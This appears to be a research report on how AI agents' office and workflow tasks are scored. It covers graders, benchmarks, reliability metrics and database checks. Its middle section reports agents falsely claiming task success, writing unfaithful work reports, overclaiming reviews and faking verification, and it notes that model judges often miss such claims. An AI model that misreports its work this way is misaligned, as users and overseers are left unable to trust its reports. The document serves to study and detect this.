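# Scoring an AI agent's work product or its final answer: how document and workflow tasks are evaluated

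## What can an evaluation of an AI agent score?

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools, together with the software that runs it. A chatbot returns text, but an agent can also open a file, search a mailbox, run a program or write to a database, then look at the result and choose its next step. People now give agents a good deal of office work, such as revising documents, updating customer records and passing cases to the right department. Evaluating an agent on such work means giving it a task, letting it run, and scoring the result.

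Deciding what to score is difficult because an agent that finishes a job usually leaves both a closing message to the user and changes in files or systems, and the two may not agree. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

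### The parts of an evaluation

The harness is the software around the model that supplies context, carries out the model's tool calls, keeps memory and handles errors. (The separate software that sets up tasks, records runs and adds up scores is called the evaluation harness.) A model cannot edit a contract without some harness, so a score always measures the model and the harness together.

An agent's score can depend heavily on its harness. In *StagedWorkspace*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in their own harness on *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a set of 133 questions about US Treasury publications. It got 63.9% right, while the best published figure for the same model, searching the same full collection, was 29.3%. The two runs differed in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed to any one feature. Hua and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, in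 which they held the model, prompt and grader fixed and changed only how the agent could read the files. Agents that could both search extracted text and open the originals scored 8.3 to 12.1 percentage points higher than agents limited to whichever of those two methods scored lower.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare agents. The grader, which can be a program, a person or another language model, decides whether an attempt succeeded. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including every message, tool call, tool result and edit. The final answer is the last message the agent sends to the user, including any text it offers for pasting. The scoring object is what the grader inspects to reach its verdict, and it may be the trajectory, the final answer or something outside the conversation.

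### A contract task

In an invented example, a company and its supplier have agreed that either side must give 60 days' notice to end their contract, instead of 30. A user tells an agent to change the notice period in the Word file, update the contract register, and route the case to the legal queue. The register is a database with one record per contract, and staff rely on it for deadlines. The legal queue is the list from which the company's lawyers pick cases to review.

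Suppose the agent reads the contract, replies with a good replacement clause, and then stops. The clause gives 60 days, uses the contract's defined terms, and fits the numbering.

| Where to look | Before the run | What the task requires | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice clause in the Word file | 30 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Notice period in the contract register | 30 days | 60 days | 30 days |
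| Location of the case | Purchasing queue | Legal queue | Purchasing queue |

The agent has completed none of the three parts of the task. A grader that compared the reply with a lawyer's model clause would pass this run, but one that checked the file, the register and the queue would fail it on all three. The run is evidence that the agent can draft a sound clause, which takes skill, but not that it can find the right file, edit it without breaking it, or use the company's systems.

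Errors in the other direction are just as easy to construct. An agent might make all three changes correctly but reply only "Done", which a text comparison would mark as a failure. Or it might edit the Word file but not update the register, leaving the company with two contradictory documents, which is arguably worse than changing neither.

### Four levels

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry out digital work, sorts benchmarks into four levels: answer, artifact, environment state and workflow. One run may produce several kinds of evidence, but the survey classifies each benchmark by the object that determines final acceptance.

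At the answer level, the grader checks a piece of text, a number or a label. In *OfficeQA Pro*, for example, an agent may search about 697 issues of the *Treasury Bulletin*, going back to 1939, and do a calculation with what it finds, but the grader checks only whether the final figure is an exact match. This method takes little effort and gives a clear result when a question has one right answer. However, as Xu and colleagues point out, a correct answer does not establish that the operations behind it were correct.

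At the artifact level, the grader inspects something the agent made or modified, such as a document or code. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 office tasks that take a person 2.32 hours on average and end in a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file. A program scores the file against a detailed list of requirements and deducts points for unintended damage. The agent may click through menus or write a script without affecting its score.

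The environment state is the condition of a website, application or business system after the run. *WorkBench* (2024) provides a simulated workplace with five databases: a calendar, an inbox, website statistics, customer records and a project board. It grades with a state check, in which a program compares the records left after the run with those the task required. An agent can take any route to the right state and can correct its own mistakes on the way. The benchmark leaves out questions whose answers don't change the records, because, as *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) notes, a state check cannot grade them.

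The workflow level covers jobs that run across several steps, applications or files. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) simulates 47 business applications. In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent must look up a priority policy in a spreadsheet, work out which of the two takes priority, mark the other as rescheduled, and post a summary with both ID numbers to a Slack channel. When a task calls for judgement, such as how urgent a request is, the agent must record its decision as a score, a status or a choice of queue so that a program can check it.

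This last level is less distinct than the other three. Shepard and Salimans grade only the end state of the connected applications, which is the same kind of inspection as in *WorkBench* but across more systems. Other benchmarks that Xu and colleagues place at the workflow level also examine the trajectory, and one of them gives zero to any run that contains a forbidden event. The label therefore indicates how much work a score covers, but readers have to check the scoring rules to learn what the grader inspected.

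In the contract task, the clause in the chat is an answer, the Word file is an artifact in the survey's sense, and the register entry is part of the environment state. The whole job, with the file, register and queue in agreement, is a workflow. From here on, this report uses "artifact" more broadly than the survey does, to mean any work product that remains after a run, such as a file, a changed record or a routed item. Files and records need different checks, but colleagues rely on both after the agent has stopped.

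### From matching answers to checking records

For most of their history, tests of language models scored only the model's answers. A multiple-choice exam such as MMLU reports the percentage of questions answered correctly, and BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the overlap between a model's text and a reference text. Comparison with a reference works badly for code, because two correct programs may have hardly a line in common. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) therefore counted a program as correct if it passed unit tests, which are short checks that run the code and test whether it behaves as intended.

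*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to real software, using 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives an issue and the codebase and produces a patch, a file specifying which lines to change. The evaluators apply the patch and run the project's tests. At least one test that failed before must now pass, and a median of 51 further tests check that the rest of the software still works. The best model of 2023 resolved 1.96% of the issues. On SWE-bench Verified, a later, manually vetted version, Anthropic reports that scores rose from 40% to over 80% within one year.

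At about the same time, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system for *WebArena*, and wrote 812 tasks for them. If the task is to find information, the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer by exact match, by looking for required phrases, or by having GPT-4 judge whether the meaning is the same. If the task is to change the site, a program checks the underlying database or the content of the page.

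Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, joined the two in a single score. Their agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The reward for a conversation is a product,

r = r_action × r_output,

in which each factor is 0 or 1. The first factor is 1 only if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second only if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. In one task a customer wants either to return a water bottle or to exchange two other items, whichever saves more, and wants to hear both amounts. The database must show the return and no other change, and the messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. An agent that makes the right return but leaves out a figure scores zero. Later designs add to the list, among them *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), with checks on backend records, side effects (changes the task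 did not ask for) and dialogue.

Agents now complete most of the tasks in some of these tests. On *WorkBench*, GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks in March 2024, and Claude Fable 5 completed 98% in June 2026. Styles and Miller treat the rise as an upper bound on real progress, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and newer models may have seen them in training.

### Task validity and outcome validity

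A high score is informative only if two conditions hold, which *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can pass a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that a pass from the grader shows that the agent did the task. In its strict form, outcome validity also requires that the grader not reject good work.

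The contract task can fail on either task validity or outcome validity. If someone had mistakenly entered 60 days in the register during setup, an agent that never touched the register would pass that check, and task validity would fail. Task validity would also fail if the agent's account had no permission to edit the register, because no agent could then pass. Outcome validity would fail if the grader only searched the Word file for "60 days", because an agent could pass by pasting the new sentence at the end of the document and leaving the old clause in place.

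Styles and Miller found and fixed such flaws in *WorkBench*. In 56 tasks that called for a chart, the grader could reject a correct chart because its file name had a different end date, which is a failure of outcome validity. Other tasks required the agent to assign work to the person with the fewest tasks, but the search tool returned at most five results, so no agent could count them properly. This is a failure of task validity. GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one, so some of the difference between 43% and 98% comes from a fairer test.

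Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks. They found flaws in outcome validity in seven, including SWE-bench Verified, and flaws in task validity in seven, including τ-bench.

### One try or several

Language models produce their output partly at random, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one try and fail on the next. Researchers use three measures to account for this. Pass@1 is the average success rate on a single try. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k tries succeed.

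Suppose an agent attempts the contract task five times, each time with a fresh copy of the file, the register and the queue, and succeeds three times. Its pass@1 is 3/5, or 60%. There are ten ways to pick two of the five runs. Nine of those pairs contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 90%. Only three pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 30%. The gap widens at k = 3. Every set of three runs contains a success, so pass@3 is 100%, but only one of the ten sets consists entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 10%.

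In general, for n runs with c successes,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A benchmark reports the average over its tasks. It is tempting to skip the counting and plug the observed 60% into the usual probability formula, which gives 1 − 0.4² = 84% for pass@2. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* warns that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. For pass^k it errs the other way, with 36% in place of 30%. Five runs are a small sample in any case, and a pass@3 of 100% here means only that the agent failed no more than twice.

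An average success rate can also hide differences between tasks. In the retail tasks of *τ-bench*, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single tries, and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight tries at a task, was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure is much higher because the agent was dependable on some tasks and nearly always failed others.

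Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents whose users expect the same result every time. The contract task belongs in the second group because the agent edits the company's contract register, and a failed first try may already have put the wrong notice period in the record. A programmer can discard four bad patches and keep the fifth, and a benchmark can reset its databases after every failed run, but the company has no such reset for its register.

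## How often does an agent's final message misstate the work it left behind?

A user who hands over the contract task may read only the agent's closing message, not the register. If the message is wrong, the error can stay hidden until somebody misses a notice deadline. A false success is a run in which the agent reports completion but the required result is absent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database has no record of it.

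Estimates of the share of failed runs that end in a claim of success range from 3% to over 80%, depending on the tasks, the agent and what researchers count as a claim.

### Failed runs in customer service

Advani took 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds a telecom company to the shop and the airline. The runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each run had a reward of 1 or 0 for its final state; 8,146 succeeded and 1,730 failed.

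Advani then sorted the failures by the wording of the closing message, using two lists of text patterns. The first list matched claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set", and the second matched refusals and hand-offs, such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human". Of the failures, 616 (35.6%) matched only the first list and counted as false successes, 753 (43.5%) matched only the second and counted as honest failures, and the other 361 (20.9%) matched both or neither and counted as ambiguous.

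| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of the failed runs in each domain. In telecom, unlike the other two domains, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state, so an agent that wrongly announces a repair may hear immediately that the phone still doesn't work. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only such domain, has just 15 false successes, and differs from the others in other ways too.

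Differences between models were just as large. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview's, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. According to Advani, Qwen tended to reason in these runs that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Sorting by text patterns is crude, so human annotators classified 200 of the failed runs themselves before seeing the pattern-based labels. They agreed with the labels in 91.5% of cases. Two people who labelled at random would also agree sometimes, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

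κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here chance agreement is about 47%, which gives (0.915 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 0.84, close to the 0.86 that Advani reports. Both values are high, although the sample left out the ambiguous runs, where people would probably agree less.

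A more serious limitation is that a run is labelled a false success if it earns a reward of 0 and ends with a confident message. Advani did not check every claimed action against the database. Suppose an agent on the contract task updates the register, forgets to route the case, and ends with "The register has been updated." The run would count as a false success because it earns 0 and the message matches the first list, even though the message is true. The message still misleads by omission, but that is milder than a false claim, and some of the 616 cases may be of this kind.

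### The effect on a score

The 8,146 real successes are 82.5% of all runs. A grader that accepted every completion message would also count the 616 false successes, for a total of 8,762 runs, or 88.7%. Counting the ambiguous runs as successes too would raise the score to 92.4%.

This calculation assumes that agents also announce completion when they succeed. Advani does not report whether they do, but it is plausible. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a set of robot-manipulation tasks, three agent configurations claimed success in 98%, 97% and 88% of their successful attempts.

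On the same assumption, 7% of completion messages (616 of 8,762) are false, which is the more useful figure for a customer. The share is about 11% for the airline, 12% for the shop and 0.4% for the telecom company.

An inflation of six points matters more because its size varies between models. Suppose two agents each fail 20% of their tasks, but one reports its failures as successes at GPT-5.2's rate and the other at Qwen's. A grader that read only the closing messages would give the first agent 82.6% and the second 95.8%. The second would lead by 13 points because its messages are less reliable, even though the agents are equally capable.

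### Status claims in AppWorld

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where the result does not depend on anyone's choice of words. AppWorld simulates personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an agent finishes, it writes a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, and separate tests check whether it made the required changes in the apps. A run is a false success if its status is "success" but it fails the tests.

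Two of the four agent designs in the public data wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever they had done. Their status carried no information, so Advani excluded both designs, along with runs that stopped without writing a status. That left 1,879 failed runs from the other two designs. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

This figure is weak evidence about current agents because the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are much older than those in the τ²-bench data. Advani's counts imply that agents in these two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of their success claims were false, compared with 7% in τ²-bench. Most of that difference comes from how often the agents failed, since an agent that fails most of its tasks will make many false claims unless it is very good at noticing failure.

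False claims made up a larger share of failures on the easiest tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%). On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success averaged 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that reported failure. Typically, the agent looked things up repeatedly, changed nothing, and declared the task complete.

### Why model judges missed false successes

A company that uses an agent on live work has no answer key to compare the records with. A common substitute is a model judge, a language model that grades from the material in its prompt. Advani gave five judge models about 300 τ²-bench transcripts and asked, for each transcript, whether the agent had completed the task and how confident the judge was. Advani then used the replies to compute a suspicion score between 0 and 1 for every run.

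Judges were evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. For example, if two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two true successes score 0.6 and 0.2, the false success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect judge would get 1.

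The best AUROC any judge reached was 0.64. Advani tried prompting the judges to go through the transcript turn by turn or work through a checklist, and tried removing some or all of the agent's own prose from the transcript. When three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the list of expected actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 each scored 0.53.

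Confident closing language accounts for part of the problem. Advani compared the judges' suspicion scores for false successes and honest failures. All of these runs had failed, so an accurate judge would have been about equally suspicious of both. For the three judges Advani examined this way, average suspicion was 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent ended by claiming success.

However, wording can't be the whole explanation. When Advani deleted the closing message, the Sonnet 4.5 judge improved only from 0.58 to 0.64, and it scored 0.61 when all of the agent's prose was removed. The judge still had to work out from the tool calls whether the agent had made the right changes, and it usually could not. All five judges are old by the standards of late 2026, so the ceiling of 0.64 may not apply to newer models. It does not apply to agent judges, which open files and query records themselves.

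Advani also tested judges on AppWorld, where the best AUROC was 0.54. This result is much weaker evidence because the test compared false successes with honest failures. Every run had failed, so a perfect judge would have marked them all as failures and scored about 0.5.

### Simple text classifiers

Much simpler programs did better on the same τ²-bench problem. Advani's classifiers count the words and two-word phrases in a run, give more weight to those that are rare across the collection, and learn from labelled runs which ones are associated with false success. On tasks absent from the training data, the simplest version reached an AUROC of 0.85, while a more elaborate statistical model and a 184-million-parameter neural network both reached 0.83. A classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge call.

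Advani also reports that if people reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs, they would find 72% of false successes with a classifier and 13% with the best judge. Those two percentages do not compare like with like. The share of false successes in a sample equals

(share flagged × precision) / recall,

where precision is the fraction of flagged runs that really are false successes, and recall is the fraction of false successes that get flagged. With the published precision of 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge, this gives 7% for the classifier's sample and 45% for the judge's. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of them. AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are, which makes it the fairer comparison, and there the classifier keeps a clear lead. The classifier did have labelled examples to learn from, while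 the judges had none.

One objection is that the method is circular, because the classifier reads the same wording in the closing messages that Advani used to select the false successes. Every false success had to contain a phrase from the first list, but true successes did not have to. A classifier could therefore score well by learning the selection rule, without learning anything about whether the work was done.

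Advani ran three checks on whether the classifier depends on particular wording. In the first, removing the 30 most informative terms lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939 when training and test runs came from the same tasks. That is reassuring but not decisive, since those terms carried only 22% of the total weight and related phrases may have taken their place. In the second, training on everything except the closing message gave 0.924, against 0.934 for the closing message alone. This is the best of the three checks, because it shows that the rest of the run also contains a signal. The third used AppWorld, where the label comes from a database field and the classifier sees only the sequence of calls to the apps. The classifier scored 0.95, but its task was to separate failed runs that claimed success from failed runs that did not, which anyone can do by reading the status field. The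 result rules out an effect of wording, but does not show that the classifier can tell false claims from true ones.

The classifiers also learn vocabulary specific to one business. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the best AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought it back to 0.83. Advani recommends using the classifiers to choose which runs a person should review, and suggests checking directly against the records where the stakes are high.

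### Work reports from coding agents

A coding agent often ends with a report on what it changed, what it tested and why the problem arose, whereas a customer-service agent may close with a single claim. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared each claim in 435 such coding reports with the record of the session up to that point. The reports came from real sessions that developers had agreed to have logged publicly. The researchers counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. The absence of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

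The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The rate per report is high partly because reports contain many claims. The 409 reports later used to test a detector contained 2,356 claims that annotators could settle, nearly six per report.

Yang and colleagues categorized the errors in a separate set of 339 claims that the agent had conceded or corrected after a user challenged them. Some claims fall into more than one category.

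| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent wrote that a program prints no completion message in trial runs, but the user had a trial run that contained one |
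| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported that a fix was already in a pull request, which had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

These shares cover only errors that somebody noticed, and a developer is more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a wrong explanation of why it failed. In many cases the agent had done real work. For example, the agent that pushed to the wrong branch had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the tests couldn't show which branch the changes had gone to.

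Resolving a challenged report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably with the broken software rather than the report. These figures exclude errors that no one caught, which may cause more trouble.

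Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and check each one against the session record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model, given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct.

FaithDetector and Advani's judges are all language models that read transcripts. FaithDetector's better results may be partly due to its newer model, but its question is also easier to answer from a transcript. Yang and colleagues' annotators reached their verdicts by reading the same records as the detector, so those records contained the evidence for each scored claim. Advani's judges had to infer the state of a database they could not see. Because the annotators and the detector relied on the same evidence, they may make the same mistakes, as Yang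 and colleagues acknowledge.

It is unclear whether the problem is shrinking. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of these episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting by the agent. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became rarer overall while the share involving inaccurate reports rose, so the absolute number of inaccurate reports may have fallen. The rise was not statistically significant within either of the two types of coding tool studied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

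### Agents that check their own work

An agent may report that it has tested its work even when the work is wrong. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3, running in a harness called openJiuwen, failed on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. Ten of the runs ended without a final report. In all of the other 35, the agent reported that it had verified every requirement.

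One of these tasks was to design a chip for a small game console whose video output had to match a reference image exactly. The agent did not have the reference, so it built its own model of the console to compare against. Real repairs reduced the mismatch by a factor of more than 100. To remove the rest, the agent compared frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of its own model, got a difference of zero, and reported a pixel-perfect result. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. With a different harness, the same AI model repaired the remaining defect and passed.

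Li and colleagues attribute such reports to the agent having to write its own acceptance test because it cannot see the grader's. If its test is wrong, running it again doesn't help. The openJiuwen harness prompted the agent to recheck all requirements in 54 of the 63 tasks, but this did not decide the outcome in any of the matched runs that the researchers read. In three of the 35 cases, the agent noticed a discrepancy but attributed it to something other than its own work, such as a fault in its test setup.

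The result covers one model in one harness, with one counted run per task. Kimi K3 passed only 18 of the 63 tasks. Even if it reported full verification on all 18, two thirds of its reports of full verification would have been false.

### False reports and failed tasks

Whether an agent finished a task is a separate question from whether it described its work correctly. In the contract task, an agent can do both, only one, or neither.

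| | Accurate report | Inaccurate report |
|---|---|---|
| **Task done** | The agent lists the three changes it made | The agent lists the three changes and adds that it notified the supplier, which it did not do |
| **Task not done** | The agent reports that it edited the file but could not open the register | The agent reports that everything is up to date, but the register still gives 30 days |

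Checking the final state of the file, register and queue separates the top row from the bottom row, but both cells in the top row would pass. The top-right cell is one form of corrupt success, in which an agent reaches the required end state by breaking a rule or misinforming the user. To tell the columns apart, a grader has to compare the report with the record of the run.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review files for jobs such as a security audit of a billing service and report how much they had covered. The researchers then compared each report with the tool records of which files the agent had read. They counted a file as read if the agent had read even one line that appeared in no other file.

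Agents failed to cover every file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs the agent claimed a complete review, in 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in 152 it disclosed the gap. Smyth and colleagues class the first two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, as misleading. They designed the tasks to demand thoroughness after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for office work in general.

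Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents missed 32% of them in complete reviews, 58% in reviews they falsely called complete, and 77% in reviews where they disclosed that they hadn't finished. The reviews in the last group were the worst, but the user knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

These figures don't show that any agent intended to deceive. Smyth and colleagues avoid guessing at intent by defining an overclaim as a report that the agent's own record contradicts. Several ordinary causes would produce the same numbers. The agent may have received bad information. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response, and finished without checking the order status. Or the agent may have reported success without looking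 again. In *RUIBench* (2026), another set of robot tasks, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed runs and Codex in 70.9%, and they made most of these false claims (70% and 92%, respectively) without taking another observation.

An agent may report completion simply to end a run. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes agents in simulated environments that reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default exit, and their behaviour alone doesn't show which. The two AppWorld designs that always wrote "success" fit the second description. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion, because a grader given only a convincing summary cannot tell whether the work was finished, but they did not test this.

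Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the task. An evaluator would keep the work fixed and compare an overstated report, an accurate one and an overcautious one. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate report should get full marks for reporting. The overcautious report is included because an agent penalised only for false claims could avoid them by claiming almost nothing.

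## How are changes to databases and business records checked?

Whatever the agent reports, a fair check of the contract register requires the evaluator to know what the records contained before the run, decide what they should contain afterwards, and make sure that only the agent changed them in between.

In 2026 Microsoft released ThinkingBox, a system for running tests of this kind. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* introduces it with the example of a hotel booking. A guest asks an AI travel agent for a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines. The agent asks for the booking reference, looks up the reservation, and tells the guest it has added the request. But the booking's special requests field is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

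### One run in ThinkingBox

The quiet-room task begins with a confirmed booking that has no special requests, and an open support ticket. At the end, the booking must contain the request, and the ticket must have the status "solved" and the resolution "modification-completed". Each run takes six steps:

1. The software loads the task, including the starting records, the company's policies, the permitted tools and the test.
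2. It opens an isolated session with a fresh copy of the records.
3. The agent talks to a simulated user and calls tools, which can read or change the records.
4. When the conversation ends, the software collects the final message, the transcript, the tool calls and the effects, meaning the state in which the agent left the records.
5. The test, a short program, compares the effects with the expected result.
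6. The software destroys the session, even if the run has failed.

The agent can change records only through its tools, and it never sees the test. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox*, which documents an adapter for running the benchmark from other software, says the user's private information and the collected effects are also hidden from the agent. Starting each run in a fresh session matters most when evaluators repeat a task. If a second run kept the records from a successful first run, the agent could pass without doing anything.

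The simulated user is a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, with private notes for each task. It has no tools and cannot see the records. In the quiet-room task, its notes contain the booking reference, which it provides only when the agent asks, so the task also tests whether the agent collects the information it needs.

A simulated user that invents facts could make a good agent fail. *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the paper on ThinkingBox, used two AI judges to check 19,390 of the simulated user's replies, and the judges flagged 6.3% as unsupported or contradictory. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they sampled and agreed with the judges on all 60 sampled replies that the judges had cleared, so the true rate is probably nearer 3%. The judges flagged 24% of replies to GPT-5.2 but 2% of replies to Claude Opus 5, so invented facts may have affected some agents more than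 others.

The quiet-room task also requires the agent to tell the guest that the room is subject to availability, which the database doesn't record. Because the agent can phrase this in many ways, a model judge checks it by answering one yes-or-no question about the final message. Only 30 of the benchmark's 507 tasks include such a question. In the other 477, an agent that makes the right changes passes no matter what it tells the user.

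### Why a fixed order of tool calls rejects valid work

A grader could instead check the agent's tool calls against a model solution. For the quiet-room task, it might require the agent to look up the booking, look up the customer, change the booking, and update the ticket, in that order. Microsoft calls this kind of test brittle because an agent might reasonably read the ticket first, skip the customer lookup, or repeat a lookup after a temporary error.

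The ThinkingBox paper reports a run in which GPT-5.4 passed the quiet-room task with eight calls: two searches of the company's policies, four lookups and two updates. The four-call test would have failed this run.

In an example from *WorkBench*, a user asks for a new task on the "Front end" board. The agent first writes "Front End", gets an error message with the correct spelling, and tries again. The final database is correct, but a grader that compared the agent's tool calls with the expected ones would penalise the extra call.

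Some tasks require steps to happen in a certain order. An AI insurance agent that changes a policy before verifying the customer's identity breaks the rules, even though it can leave the same records as one that verifies first. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents* describes CRMAgentBench, a Salesforce benchmark that checks order. In one task, the agent must find a marketing campaign's ID before retrieving the campaign's return on investment. The check prevents the agent from passing by guessing the ID. A test can enforce a rule like this without prescribing every other step.

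### Three ways to compare the records

ThinkingBox checks the whole database by comparing two hashes. A hash is a short string computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the string. ThinkingBox computes one hash from the final database and another from a reference copy containing the correct result, called the golden state. If the hashes match, so do the records. If they differ, the software lists the fields that disagree, because the hashes don't show where the difference is.

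This check catches stray changes that nobody thought to look for, but it rejects every end state except the reference. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) points out that an agent fails if it makes the correct decision but records it with nonstandard field values. Free text is especially hard to compare. In the GPT-5.4 run above, the agent wrote a long ticket description in its own words and still passed, so the comparison can't have required one exact wording for the description. But an evaluator who exempts a field from the comparison also stops catching errors in it.

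An **assertion** is a condition on a named field that must be true, such as "the ticket's status is solved". Microsoft's example for the quiet-room task has three assertions: the booking contains the request, the ticket is solved, and the resolution is correct. Fields that no assertion mentions are not checked. This is convenient for free text, but errors in other unchecked fields will be missed.

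Assertions can also be too strict about the fields they cover. Microsoft's example assertion checks for the entry "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". In its passing run, GPT-5.4 recorded only "quiet room", which would fail that assertion. The shorter entry was reasonable because the guest in that conversation had not mentioned elevators or ice machines.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests agents on 224 tasks in working replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Its software copies every table before and after the run and computes a diff, a list of the differences between the two copies, sorted into added, deleted and updated rows. For each required change, the task's author writes an assertion that specifies the type of change, the table, conditions on the fields, and how many rows should match. In one task, the agent must delete a misfiled copy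 of a document and tag the correctly filed one, which takes one assertion about a deletion and one about an update.

The invariant, a rule that applies to every run, is that no change may go unexplained. Each difference must match an assertion or involve only fields that the author has chosen to ignore, such as the time of the last update. For a task with m assertions,

pass = clean × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₘ,

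where clean is 1 if there are no unexplained changes and 0 otherwise, and each a is 1 if its assertion holds. Pysklo and colleagues also calculate a score with partial credit, but an unexplained change reduces that to zero too. An agent that satisfies eight of ten assertions and deletes an unrelated file gets 0 out of 10, not 8.

| Check | Can pass bad work when | Can fail good work when |
|---|---|---|
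| Hash of the whole database | The error is in a field left out of the hash | The agent reaches an acceptable state other than the reference |
| Assertions on named fields | The agent damages a record that no assertion mentions | An assertion demands one exact wording or value |
| Full diff with an invariant | The error is in an ignored field, or a loose condition covers it | The agent makes a harmless change that the author did not expect |

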